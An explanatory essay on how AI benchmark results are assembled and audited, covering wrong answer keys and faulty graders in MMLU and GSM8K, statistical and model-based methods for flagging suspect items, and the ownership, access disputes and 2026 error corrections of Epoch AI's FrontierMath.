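# Who Checks the Observations Behind AI Evaluation Results, and How They Come to Be Accepted

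## What an evaluation result is made of

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The best-known kind is the benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for turning a system's answers into a number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a community of researchers shares to compare models. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Regulators have started to rely on them too, and Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a large role under the EU's AI Act, both in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk and in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust.

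A published score of 87%, for example, is an average over hundreds or thousands of recorded facts, and a person or a program could have got any of them wrong. An observation here is any recorded fact that goes into a result, such as a model's output, a grade, a visitor's vote for one of two answers, or the time a human expert needed for the same task. Checking observations is a recent practice. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that ran to the end of March 2026.

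### One question, from prompt to score

An item is one question or task in a test. An invented example is "How many prime numbers lie between 50 and 70?" The answer is four (53, 59, 61 and 67).

The record should identify the model version and the harness before any model has answered. A product name is not enough to identify the version, because a company can change the model behind the name. The record also needs the model's settings, since the same model behaves differently under different ones. Sampling temperature, for example, controls how random the choice of each word is. The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and limits during a test. It may add an instruction to reply with only a number, may or may not offer a calculator, and cuts the reply off at some length. If that length is too short, the log will show an empty answer even though the model was halfway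 through a correct one.

The next part is the model's output. For a quiz question, a reply such as "There are four" is nearly the whole record. Tests of agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, leave a much longer record. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the complete record of one attempt, with its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, a "transcript". It advises several attempts at each task because outputs vary between them. According to NAAIMES (2026), whose best-practice document appears on the site of Singapore's AI safety institute, many ordinary practices still apply to agent tests, but the tester also has to consider the agent's reliability, the scaffolding (the software around the model that lets it act) and the sandbox (the closed computing environment where it works).

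The grader checks the output against an answer key, which is a stored answer or, for many coding tasks, a hidden test that the submitted code must pass. Researchers often call the key "gold" or "ground truth", but Eriksson and colleagues point out that people always have a hand in creating it, and that it is often difficult to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's dataset was made. If whoever wrote the key for the prime-number item mistook 57 (3 × 19) for a prime and stored the answer 5, nothing in the file would look odd.

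Next, a grader decides whether the output passes. A grader can be a person, a program or another AI model, and a language model in this role is called an AI judge. A grader can make mistakes even with the correct key, 4. A program that looks for the character "4" will fail the reply "There are four." Such literal matching is common. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024, in which more than 80% of benchmarks used exact-match scores, 17% used AI judges and 13% relied on human judgment. An AI judge would accept "four", but it can also pass a fluent wrong answer that literal matching would have rejected.

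Last, the tester decides which runs count. Servers time out, harnesses crash, and testers sometimes suspect that the model found the answer key online. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 items, fails 8, and the other 2 runs crash. If the tester counts the crashes as failures, the score is 90%; if the tester drops them, it is 90 out of 98, or 91.8%. Both choices are defensible, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which one the tester made.

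### The average, and what a wrong key does to it

The arithmetic that turns grades into a score is simple. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the grade on question *i* as *s*ᵢ and the score on *n* questions as their mean:

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

When each grade is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this is the share of items passed. Miller splits each grade into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the average grade the model would earn on that question over many attempts and εᵢ is the difference due to chance on this attempt. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different grade on the same question even if nothing else changes. For pass-or-fail grades, the standard error, the usual measure of how much the score might vary by chance, is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n).

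These formulas have no term for wrong keys. On a test of 100 items with 10 wrong keys, a perfect model scores 90. If a second model's training data included the test and its keys, a problem known as contamination, and the model memorised the keys and repeats them, it scores 100 because it also gives the 10 false answers. Ranking by score then places the second model above the perfect one.

The error bar doesn't reveal the wrong answer keys either. For the perfect model, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 84 to 96 and excludes the 100 that the model would have scored with correct keys. A longer test with the same rate of wrong keys would be worse in one respect, because the interval around 90 would be narrower. Error bars reflect chance variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but a wrong key stays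 wrong on every run.

Wrong answer keys also lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 keys are wrong, a model is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, and its mistakes never match the mistakes in the key. A model that truly answers 50% of the questions correctly will then score 45 on average, and 5 of its 55 recorded failures (about one in eleven) will be right answers marked wrong. A model that truly answers 98% correctly will score 88.2 on average, and 9.8 of its 11.8 recorded failures (more than four in five) will be right answers marked wrong. A test with some wrong keys may therefore work well enough for weak models, but as models approach a perfect score, most of the failures it records are errors in the key.

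It therefore makes sense for an auditor short of time to start with the items that the best models fail. This search finds wrong answer keys that lower good models' scores, but it misses wrong keys that the models match, either because they memorized the answer or because they make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

### Three ways for a result to mislead

A wrong observation is a record that does not fit the facts, such as the answer key with 5 in it, the fail for "There are four", or a log entry with the wrong model version for a run. Someone with the right evidence can correct it by counting the primes again or reading the transcript.

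An unrepeatable observation may be a faithful record of what happened once, but a second run gives a different result. Innocent causes include Miller's εᵢ, a changed harness, and a model that its developer has since altered or withdrawn. The remedy is reproduction, a rerun by another party that yields the same result within stated error. The error has to be stated beforehand because it determines whether two runs that differ by three points agree. In the review that The Decoder covered, only 16% of benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

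A test can also fail to measure what it is supposed to measure, even when every answer key is right, every grade is fair, and a rerun gives the same result. Researchers call this a problem of validity, and it was the main concern of the review by Bean and colleagues. They found that 78% of benchmarks define what they set out to measure, but that almost half of those definitions are vague or disputed. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems meant to test mathematical reasoning, which also involves reading comprehension and logic but doesn't score them separately. Two people can agree on every grade in GSM8K and still disagree about what it measures. Who can see the transcripts and who can change a key don't matter to that disagreement in the way they do to wrong or unrepeatable observations.

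The line is not always clear. Anthropic mentions a model that "failed" an evaluation although it had found a better solution for the user. The failing grade was correct under the written criteria but wrong given the purpose of the task, and rereading the transcript cannot settle which should take priority. Cases like this need adjudication, a procedure for settling a disputed grade or answer, so somebody must have the authority to carry it out.

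### Who is in a position to check

An audit is a check of recorded observations against evidence other than the score. Several parties can attempt one, but they do not all see the same evidence.

| Auditor | Normally sees | Normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The test's maker | Items, keys, grading code, and the outputs that testers send in | The model's training data, and runs that the developer made privately |
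| The developer of the model | Its own transcripts, reasoning text and training data, and any public items | Keys to items that the maker keeps private |
| A rival developer | Public items and keys, and its own models' answers to them | The other company's transcripts and training data |
| An academic outsider | Public items and keys, and answers from models open to the public | Private items, unreleased models, training data |
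| A government body | Whatever law or agreement opens to it, plus any test items of its own | Whatever the company withholds |
| Another AI model | Whatever files the person running it supplies | Any evidence outside those files |

The people best placed to check an evaluation result often have the least incentive to check it carefully. A test's maker can check every answer key, but its reputation depends on those keys. A developer knows its own runs better than anyone but wants a high score. A rival has a motive to find errors but also to overstate them, so its audit is more credible when it publishes the disputed items for others to examine. An AI model can read ten thousand transcripts in the time a person needs for a few, but it may approve the tested model's wrong answers if both learned from the same faulty sources.

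To guard against contamination, many makers keep a private set of items so that nobody can train a model on them. Some also keep a holdout set, which they withhold even from a company that may see the rest of the test. Governments have begun to do something similar. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme that tests models on blind data, so that no model is exposed to the questions in advance. The programme will begin with large vision language models, which handle images as well as text. Hiding the items makes it much less likely that a model has memorised the answer key, but it also excludes most of the people who might have noticed a wrong key, so everyone else has to rely on the care of whoever holds the items.

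Readers may also have to trust the developer about records that an outside assessor could not check or could not publish. An assessor who cannot inspect a training log may have to rely on an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that a fact is true. Before the assessor's report is published, the developer may also insist on redaction, the removal of material from the report.

### When checking stops

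Even with good access, checking has to stop somewhere, because an answer key rests on an expert's working, the working on a textbook, and the textbook on other people's results. The philosopher Karl Popper addressed this regress in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. Scientists test theories against what he called "basic statements", which claim that a particular thing is the case at a particular place and time. Anyone can test a basic statement in turn, so the process stops only when investigators decide to accept one. Popper held that this decision can be prompted by experience but not justified by it, "no more than by thumping the table". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry describes his comparison with a jury. The jury follows rules, hears evidence and agrees on a statement of fact, which the legal system then treats as true.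 An accepted answer key has about the same standing as the jury's verdict, which may still be false and which a court can quash for that reason.

Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, had already argued that any observation report can be revised. His colleague Rudolf Carnap held that such reports, or "protocol sentences", need no verification. Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, answered with the example of a scholar who writes with both hands at once, recording with the left that he saw only a table in the room and with the right that he saw only a bird. At least one of the reports must be discarded. Neurath wanted a full report to name the observer and the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* entry, this lets others ask whether the observer was hallucinating or whether the instrument worked. Popper agreed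 that reports can be revised but thought that Neurath had left out the rules for discarding them, without which anyone can rescue a favoured theory by deleting whatever contradicts it. The same objection applies to a test maker who drops items only after seeing which ones a favoured model failed.

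## Wrong answer keys in public question sets

Anyone can download MMLU and GSM8K with their answer keys, so outsiders can audit them without permission. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. GSM8K, the set of grade-school arithmetic problems, includes a worked solution and a final number for each one. But outsiders lack time, and nobody is a specialist in all 57 MMLU subjects, so much of the effort has gone into deciding which keys to check first.

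### Errors found by reading

An early landmark paper, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt and colleagues, 2021), covered ten popular test sets. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), credit it with showing that even a small share of wrong labels can substantially distort the ranking of models.

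For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had people re-annotate part of MMLU, giving them 100 randomly drawn questions per subject. In Virology, the worst case they cite, 57% of the questions they analysed contained errors. Annotators made the final judgment from their own expertise, whether or not they found a question's source and whether or not that source agreed with MMLU. The corrected sample is called MMLU-Redux. Random sampling is slow, but it selects questions regardless of how any AI model answered them, which matters for an objection discussed below.

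In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues published re-annotations of GSM8K called GSM8K-Platinum. By those annotations, nearly 9% of the questions that Truong and colleagues worked with (88 of 997) are invalid, although Truong and colleagues also give the error rate as about 5%.

### Finding the items that do not fit

Truong and colleagues looked for a way to direct experts to suspicious items so that they would not have to read every one. They started with existing results from HELM, a public leaderboard that records which questions each model passed. These covered 90 models for GSM8K and 79 for the MMLU subjects. They put the grades in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each item, using 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

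Their next step is an assumption. Anyone who reports only a model's average score is treating that average as a sufficient summary of what the model can do. Truong and colleagues prove that whoever takes this literally, and treats the answers as independent once ability is fixed, has to accept the Rasch model, a formula from the theory of human exams:

P(model *i* passes item *j*) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. Each model has only one ability in this formula, and raising it raises the chance of passing every item. Models that pass one item should therefore tend to do better on the others, so an item that weak models pass and strong models fail does not fit the formula.

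An invented test with six models and seven items shows the calculation.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with total | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.78 | none | none | |

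Only two models pass Q4, but they are the two best, so Q4 is probably hard. Three models pass Q5, but the two best models fail it. This can happen when the key lists B but the right answer is C. Strong models work out C and are marked wrong, while weak ones guess and sometimes pick B. Q5 goes to the top of the list for review because passing it correlates negatively with overall performance.

The calculation cannot flag a key that every model contradicts (Q6) or matches (Q7), because a column of identical grades has no correlation with anything.

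Truong and colleagues tried three such statistics. To choose items for review, they used the average tetrachoric correlation, which compares each item with every other item instead of with the total. It treats each pass or fail as falling above or below a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale. A sound item can also have a negative value if the test mixes negatively correlated skills, so a negative value does not prove that the key is wrong.

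In the last step, people read the flagged items, fifty from each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical sets, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed GSM8K and MMLU's high-school mathematics. For five other MMLU subjects, including chemistry and econometrics, reviewers relied on public resources such as Wikipedia, so "expert review" refers to rather different kinds of checking. The benchmark with the highest rate of real flaws had them in 84% of its flagged items (42 of 50). This rate, the precision, doesn't account for flawed items that the statistics missed. Measured against the GSM8K-Platinum annotations, each statistic found many of GSM8K's errors early in the list and few later, and none found them all.

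Some of the errors are obvious. In one of MMLU's clinical questions, the answer marked correct is that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise, when it rises. In other cases, someone cut a question from five options to four and removed the correct one.

### The grader's share of the errors

Truong and colleagues also had human reviewers check the first 100 GSM8K questions as HELM had graded them. About 30 were invalid, and 93.3% of those were due to grading faults, which leaves roughly one wrong key and one ambiguous question. The grading program compared the last number in each reply with the key as text, so on a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars, it marked "$7" correct and "$7.00" wrong.

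DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards. Removing 88 of 997 questions can raise a score by at most nine points, so such a large rise in rank means that either the models' scores were close together or the grader had been marking right answers wrong. The grader probably accounts for more of the rise than the wrong keys do, given the number of grading faults found.

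### Twelve models against the key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for questions on which every model contradicts the key, which the correlations cannot detect. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their preprint of 1 December 2026. They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved.

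One of the 69 asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. A reader can check this with the textbook identity GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports. The purchase adds its price to consumption and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so GDP stays the same.

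The MMLU-Redux experts had already dealt with 34 of the disputed questions. Yue and Vance reviewed the remaining 35, found 29 wrong keys and left six open. The 34 are stronger independent evidence because they come from a separate review, whereas Yue and Vance judged the 29 after selecting the questions themselves because models disagreed with the key. They have published their data and code, so others can recheck the 29.

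The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given. An auditor who replaced each key with the models' answer would still have left these two questions with wrong keys.

Relying on unanimity also misses many wrong keys. Of the 85 keys in the comparison that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, all twelve models opposed only 34, so an auditor using this test would have missed 51, or 60%. If the same rate holds for the errors that MMLU-Redux had not caught, the 29 new ones come from a total of about 70, and some 40 are still in place. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the 63 are well short of a full count.

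### Copied keys

Test makers often build new tests out of old ones, and wrong keys travel with the questions. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for them with the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their formula extends the Rasch model:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The item's difficulty is now *b*, *a* measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and *c* is the chance of passing by guessing. The added parameter, *d*, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the stored answer, which should be close to 1 for a sound item. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged it if the fit with *d* at 0 explained the models' answers better. They flagged 874 items, about one in twenty, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled.

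A reading of the flagged items by hand showed that later benchmarks had copied reasoning errors from GSM8K and faulty keys from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, without changing them, sometimes into many generated variants. For example, JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, takes the right answers for its knowledge section from MMLU-Pro, and the method flagged 14 of the 97 items it could analyse there. If an item's key is wrong, an AI judge that picks the correct answer loses marks, and correcting the original file doesn't correct the copy.

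A model that reproduces wrong keys unusually often may have trained on the test. Among six reward models (models trained to score other models' answers), Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the flagged labels on preference tests, while its peers matched 38%. Land and Bikel treat this as a reason to inspect the model's training data, not as proof that it trained on the test, since its labels might match the test makers' habits for some other reason.

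### The circularity objection

All these methods except MMLU-Redux use AI models' answers to find suspect keys, and the keys are then used to grade AI models. The methods miss any mistake that the models share with the key, as with Q7 in the invented table. If the models agree on a wrong answer when the key is right, their answer may override the key.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions, each about a text whose first published version contained an error that the publisher later corrected. Of the 127 answers that matched either version, 57 (45%) matched the erroneous one. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. In one of these, about an EU rule on plastics that touch food, the models treated a mandatory test as optional. If a test maker had written the answer key from the uncorrected text, the five models'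 agreement would have seemed to confirm it.

Models can agree even on questions that have no factual answer. In *Shared Imagination*, one model invented questions about made-up concepts in fields such as physics, and other models could still answer them. Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации* reports a Russian study in which three strong models agreed on 90 of 108 health claims, but 31% of those joint verdicts differed from the medical experts'. Much of the disagreement with the experts came from models choosing "disputed" far too often. When they answered true or false, they were right 87–96% of the time.

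Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of how much two models share. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) by chance alone. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) corrects for this with the error consistency

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed rate of coinciding and c_exp the rate that accuracy alone predicts. If the two models coincide on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more shared error than chance would produce, and 1 means that the errors fall on the same questions. The formula needs a correct key, though. When the key is wrong, two models that are both right count as failing together, which raises κ. An auditor who wants to know whether the panel is independent has to measure it on items whose keys are already secure.

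Agreement among twelve models is not automatic, however. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that models with similar scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, still differ considerably in how they answer individual questions. A better test compares the models' failures with independent human judgments. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this for a set of questions about pictures, each of which ten people had answered. At most three of the ten gave the official answer on 13% of all questions, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. Failure by every model therefore strongly suggests a bad label, but in nearly half of those cases at least four people had given the official answer.

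*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar mixture in 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. It checked the items that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exams. Two of them had wrong answer keys. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

The same objection applies when an AI model also delivers the verdict. Land and Bikel's 95% relies on labels from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking of items, but Land and Bikel concede that this does not rule out biases shared across the panel. They add that strong models sometimes agree on a plausible wrong option, and that the answers alone don't show whether the models or the key are wrong. They therefore treat their list as a queue for review.

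*From Small to Large* (2026) took further steps to limit bias in its AI auditor. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing any model's answer, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every flag. The second reviewer upheld 125 of the 136 flags. On 94 questions, all twelve tested models had missed the published answer and at least eight had chosen the same alternative, but only 59 of these questions had a flag that was upheld. Hiding the models' answers keeps the auditor from copying them, but the auditor may still have learned the same mistakes. The flagged questions are now open for clinicians to review.

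The objection therefore does little to undermine the finding that 63 keys are wrong, because the models were used only to produce the list and a reader can check each key against a textbook. It does undermine any claim that the keys nobody flagged are correct.

### What human reviewers can repair

Reviewers can find errors that the models share only if they also check items on which the models agree with the key. MMLU-Redux did this by drawing questions at random. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) also did this for the labels on a cybersecurity test. Two rounds of AI review had agreed on 1,400 tasks, and reviewers who saw neither the labels nor the AI reports checked a sample of 90. They found two wrong labels, which after weighting suggests about 12 among the 1,400, though the error rate in one group could still be as high as 7.5%. Random checks like these take little effort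 and would suit MMLU and GSM8K.

An auditor can also compare documents without using models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) searched 31,312 groups of repeated Taiwanese exam questions for official keys that changed from year to year. Its program flagged 27 groups. When people read them, they found that 14 depended on figures missing from the text, 9 differed only in spacing or punctuation, and 2 were true conflicts. The method cannot detect an error that the examiners repeated every year.

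Human reviewers also miss faulty questions. Guided by the statistics, the psychologist who read GSM8K for Truong and colleagues found 16 invalid questions that the earlier human revision had missed. A reviewer can replace a wrong key or loosen a grader that rejects "$7.00", but a question with no right option, or one about a missing photograph, must be removed or rewritten. Some MMLU questions ask for the "second most common" cause of something, which varies by place and year, so a reviewer who picks one answer only replaces one arbitrary key with another. Specialists may also disagree about the answers to harder questions.

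### Scores already published

Correcting an answer key doesn't update scores that have already been published. Someone has to recompute them, which requires the models' answers to each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* has a table covering 71 models and 13,868 MMLU items, including a law question that none of the models passed, but it records only whether each answer was marked right or wrong. An auditor can drop an item with a wrong key and recalculate the average, but can't regrade the item because the table doesn't show which option a model chose when it was marked wrong.

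How much a recalculation matters depends on whether the errors affect all models equally. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 flagged medical questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the order of the twelve almost unchanged, with one model moving ahead of another it had been tied with. An error that penalises one model's habits, such as writing prices with two decimals, can distort a ranking far more.

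The corrections are kept in separate files. MMLU-Redux is on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and Land and Bikel have posted their list of suspect items there too. No single body appears to be responsible for merging such lists or for deciding which answer is correct when they conflict. The Stanford AI Lab post about the work of Truong and colleagues calls the prevailing habit "publish-and-forget". They recommend adding new models to the panel every quarter and rerunning the search.

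Researchers still use the full set. In August 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* scored 49 model versions on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. It then drew 1,000 questions from the 1,032 that all 49 had answered correctly, to serve as a shared set of correct answers. A question with a wrong key could enter that set only if all 49 versions had matched the key, in which case their answers would not reveal the error.

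## FrontierMath, a private test corrected by its owner

Yue and Vance could challenge MMLU's answer keys because anyone can download them. Almost nobody can do the same for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch has published twelve of the problems and keeps the rest private to guard against contamination. In June 2026 it announced that it had dealt with errors in 42% of the set, but outsiders cannot look at the changes.

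### Writing and reviewing the problems

More than 60 mathematicians helped create the set. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) required each problem to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Each problem also had to be "guessproof", meaning that anyone who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other experts then reviewed each problem for mistakes and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

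A model under test can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short function that returns its answer. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. Nobody grades the reasoning behind the answer. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone that models solved with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. He accepted the solutions as valid, so the passes are correct observations, though they may not show that the models understood the mathematics.

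### What OpenAI owns and what it can see

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 questions at the core of FrontierMath (later called Tiers 1 to 3). Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. Epoch may test any company's model on the questions and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI has the questions and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the questions.

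Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the most exact count, which covers the private problems as they were before the 2026 corrections.

| Part of the set | Private problems | Problems OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

On Tier 4 the protection is stronger, because OpenAI has neither the text nor the solution of the other 20 problems.

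The public learned about this arrangement late. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper, without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed that the contributing mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch then published the terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* covers the dispute.

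Epoch conceded that it had not communicated clearly. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, but it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and many of them did not know. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that it should have pushed harder to be open from the start. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. OpenAI held the answer keys when it announced o3's record score, and no outsider had confirmed the result. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but he told readers that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set, which it was still developing.

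Epoch's conflict-of-interest statement now appears below the original announcement. Besiroglu and colleagues write there that OpenAI "fully owns" the 300 questions and has all the problems and solutions except for 50 randomly selected solutions, which were withheld. They add that Epoch keeps the right to run and publish evaluations on all the questions. The version with the holdout set is listed as "FrontierMath_XX-XX-25", with a placeholder where the date should be. The page for the corrected version links to the statement and carries a shorter notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

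### OpenAI's scores for o3, and Epoch's

Epoch's own runs did not reproduce the 25.2%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives Epoch's standings as of September 2025. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 led with 24.83%, and o3 came fifth, behind o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%.

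Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest why the scores differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold, it may have given the models more computing time, or the two organisations may have used different problems (OpenAI's 180 from November 2024 and Epoch's 290 from February 2025). If the larger set includes the smaller one, the choice of problems cannot fully explain the difference for o3-mini. Its 11% on Epoch's 290 problems is about 32 passes, and even if all 32 were among OpenAI's 180, the score there would be only 18%. In that case, the scaffold or the computing time must have contributed, and both organisations' figures may be accurate for their different set-ups.

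OpenAI's access to the answers raised the possibility that it had trained its models on them. Such models should do much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds, and a model that had memorised the solutions would solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI compared later models' results on Tier 4 and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it did not. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55% of the two groups, respectively.

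The results on Tiers 1 to 3 are less conclusive. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, a difference that Epoch AI found not statistically significant. But OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 problems, so the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, and the test could easily miss an unfair advantage of less than about 15 points. None of these runs involved o3.

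### From one error in twenty to two in five

Besiroglu and colleagues gave the first estimate of the error rate at the launch. They reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, and compared this with the error rate in ImageNet, a well-known image dataset. They planned to expand the expert reviews and pay more bounties to people who found mistakes.

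Epoch found some mistakes only when it tested models on the problems. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers, and five model versions gained a pass. Epoch also corrected an error in the other problem's statement and reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, of which two passed. It found another error in one of the public problems. Several models had been giving 281718171540, the correct answer to the question as printed, but the author had meant to ask a different question.

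On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. It thought most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June and gave the counts in its changelog.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
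| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 42.7% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The total is (135 + 12) / 350 = 147 / 350, or 42%.

That is more than eight times the first estimate, and chance in the sampling is a poor explanation. If the true rate had already been 42% and the second reviewers had looked at only 20 problems, the chance that their sample would contain at most one faulty problem is about 3 in 10,000. Either problems added later were much worse, or the 2026 review counted faults that the earlier reviewers would have let pass, or the earlier reviewers missed most of the faults. The last seems likely to be a large part of the explanation. A reviewer with a day to spare can confirm that a long argument looks sound without redoing every step, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical".

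Epoch has explained much less about how it reached its verdicts. Its notices give little more than the counts and the order of events (models flagged problems, then people reviewed them). Epoch does not appear to have published a fuller account, and Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of its work on the subject, has no entry for the audit among its items from October 2025 to September 2026. So it isn't public which models did the reviewing, whether they saw the stored solution before working the problem, how many flags the human reviewers rejected, or whether the original authors approved the changes. The choice of model also matters for secrecy, because a model can review a private problem only if someone sends it the text.

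### Scores before and after

Epoch AI reports that the ranking of models on version 2 is similar to the old one and that all scores are higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the release with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

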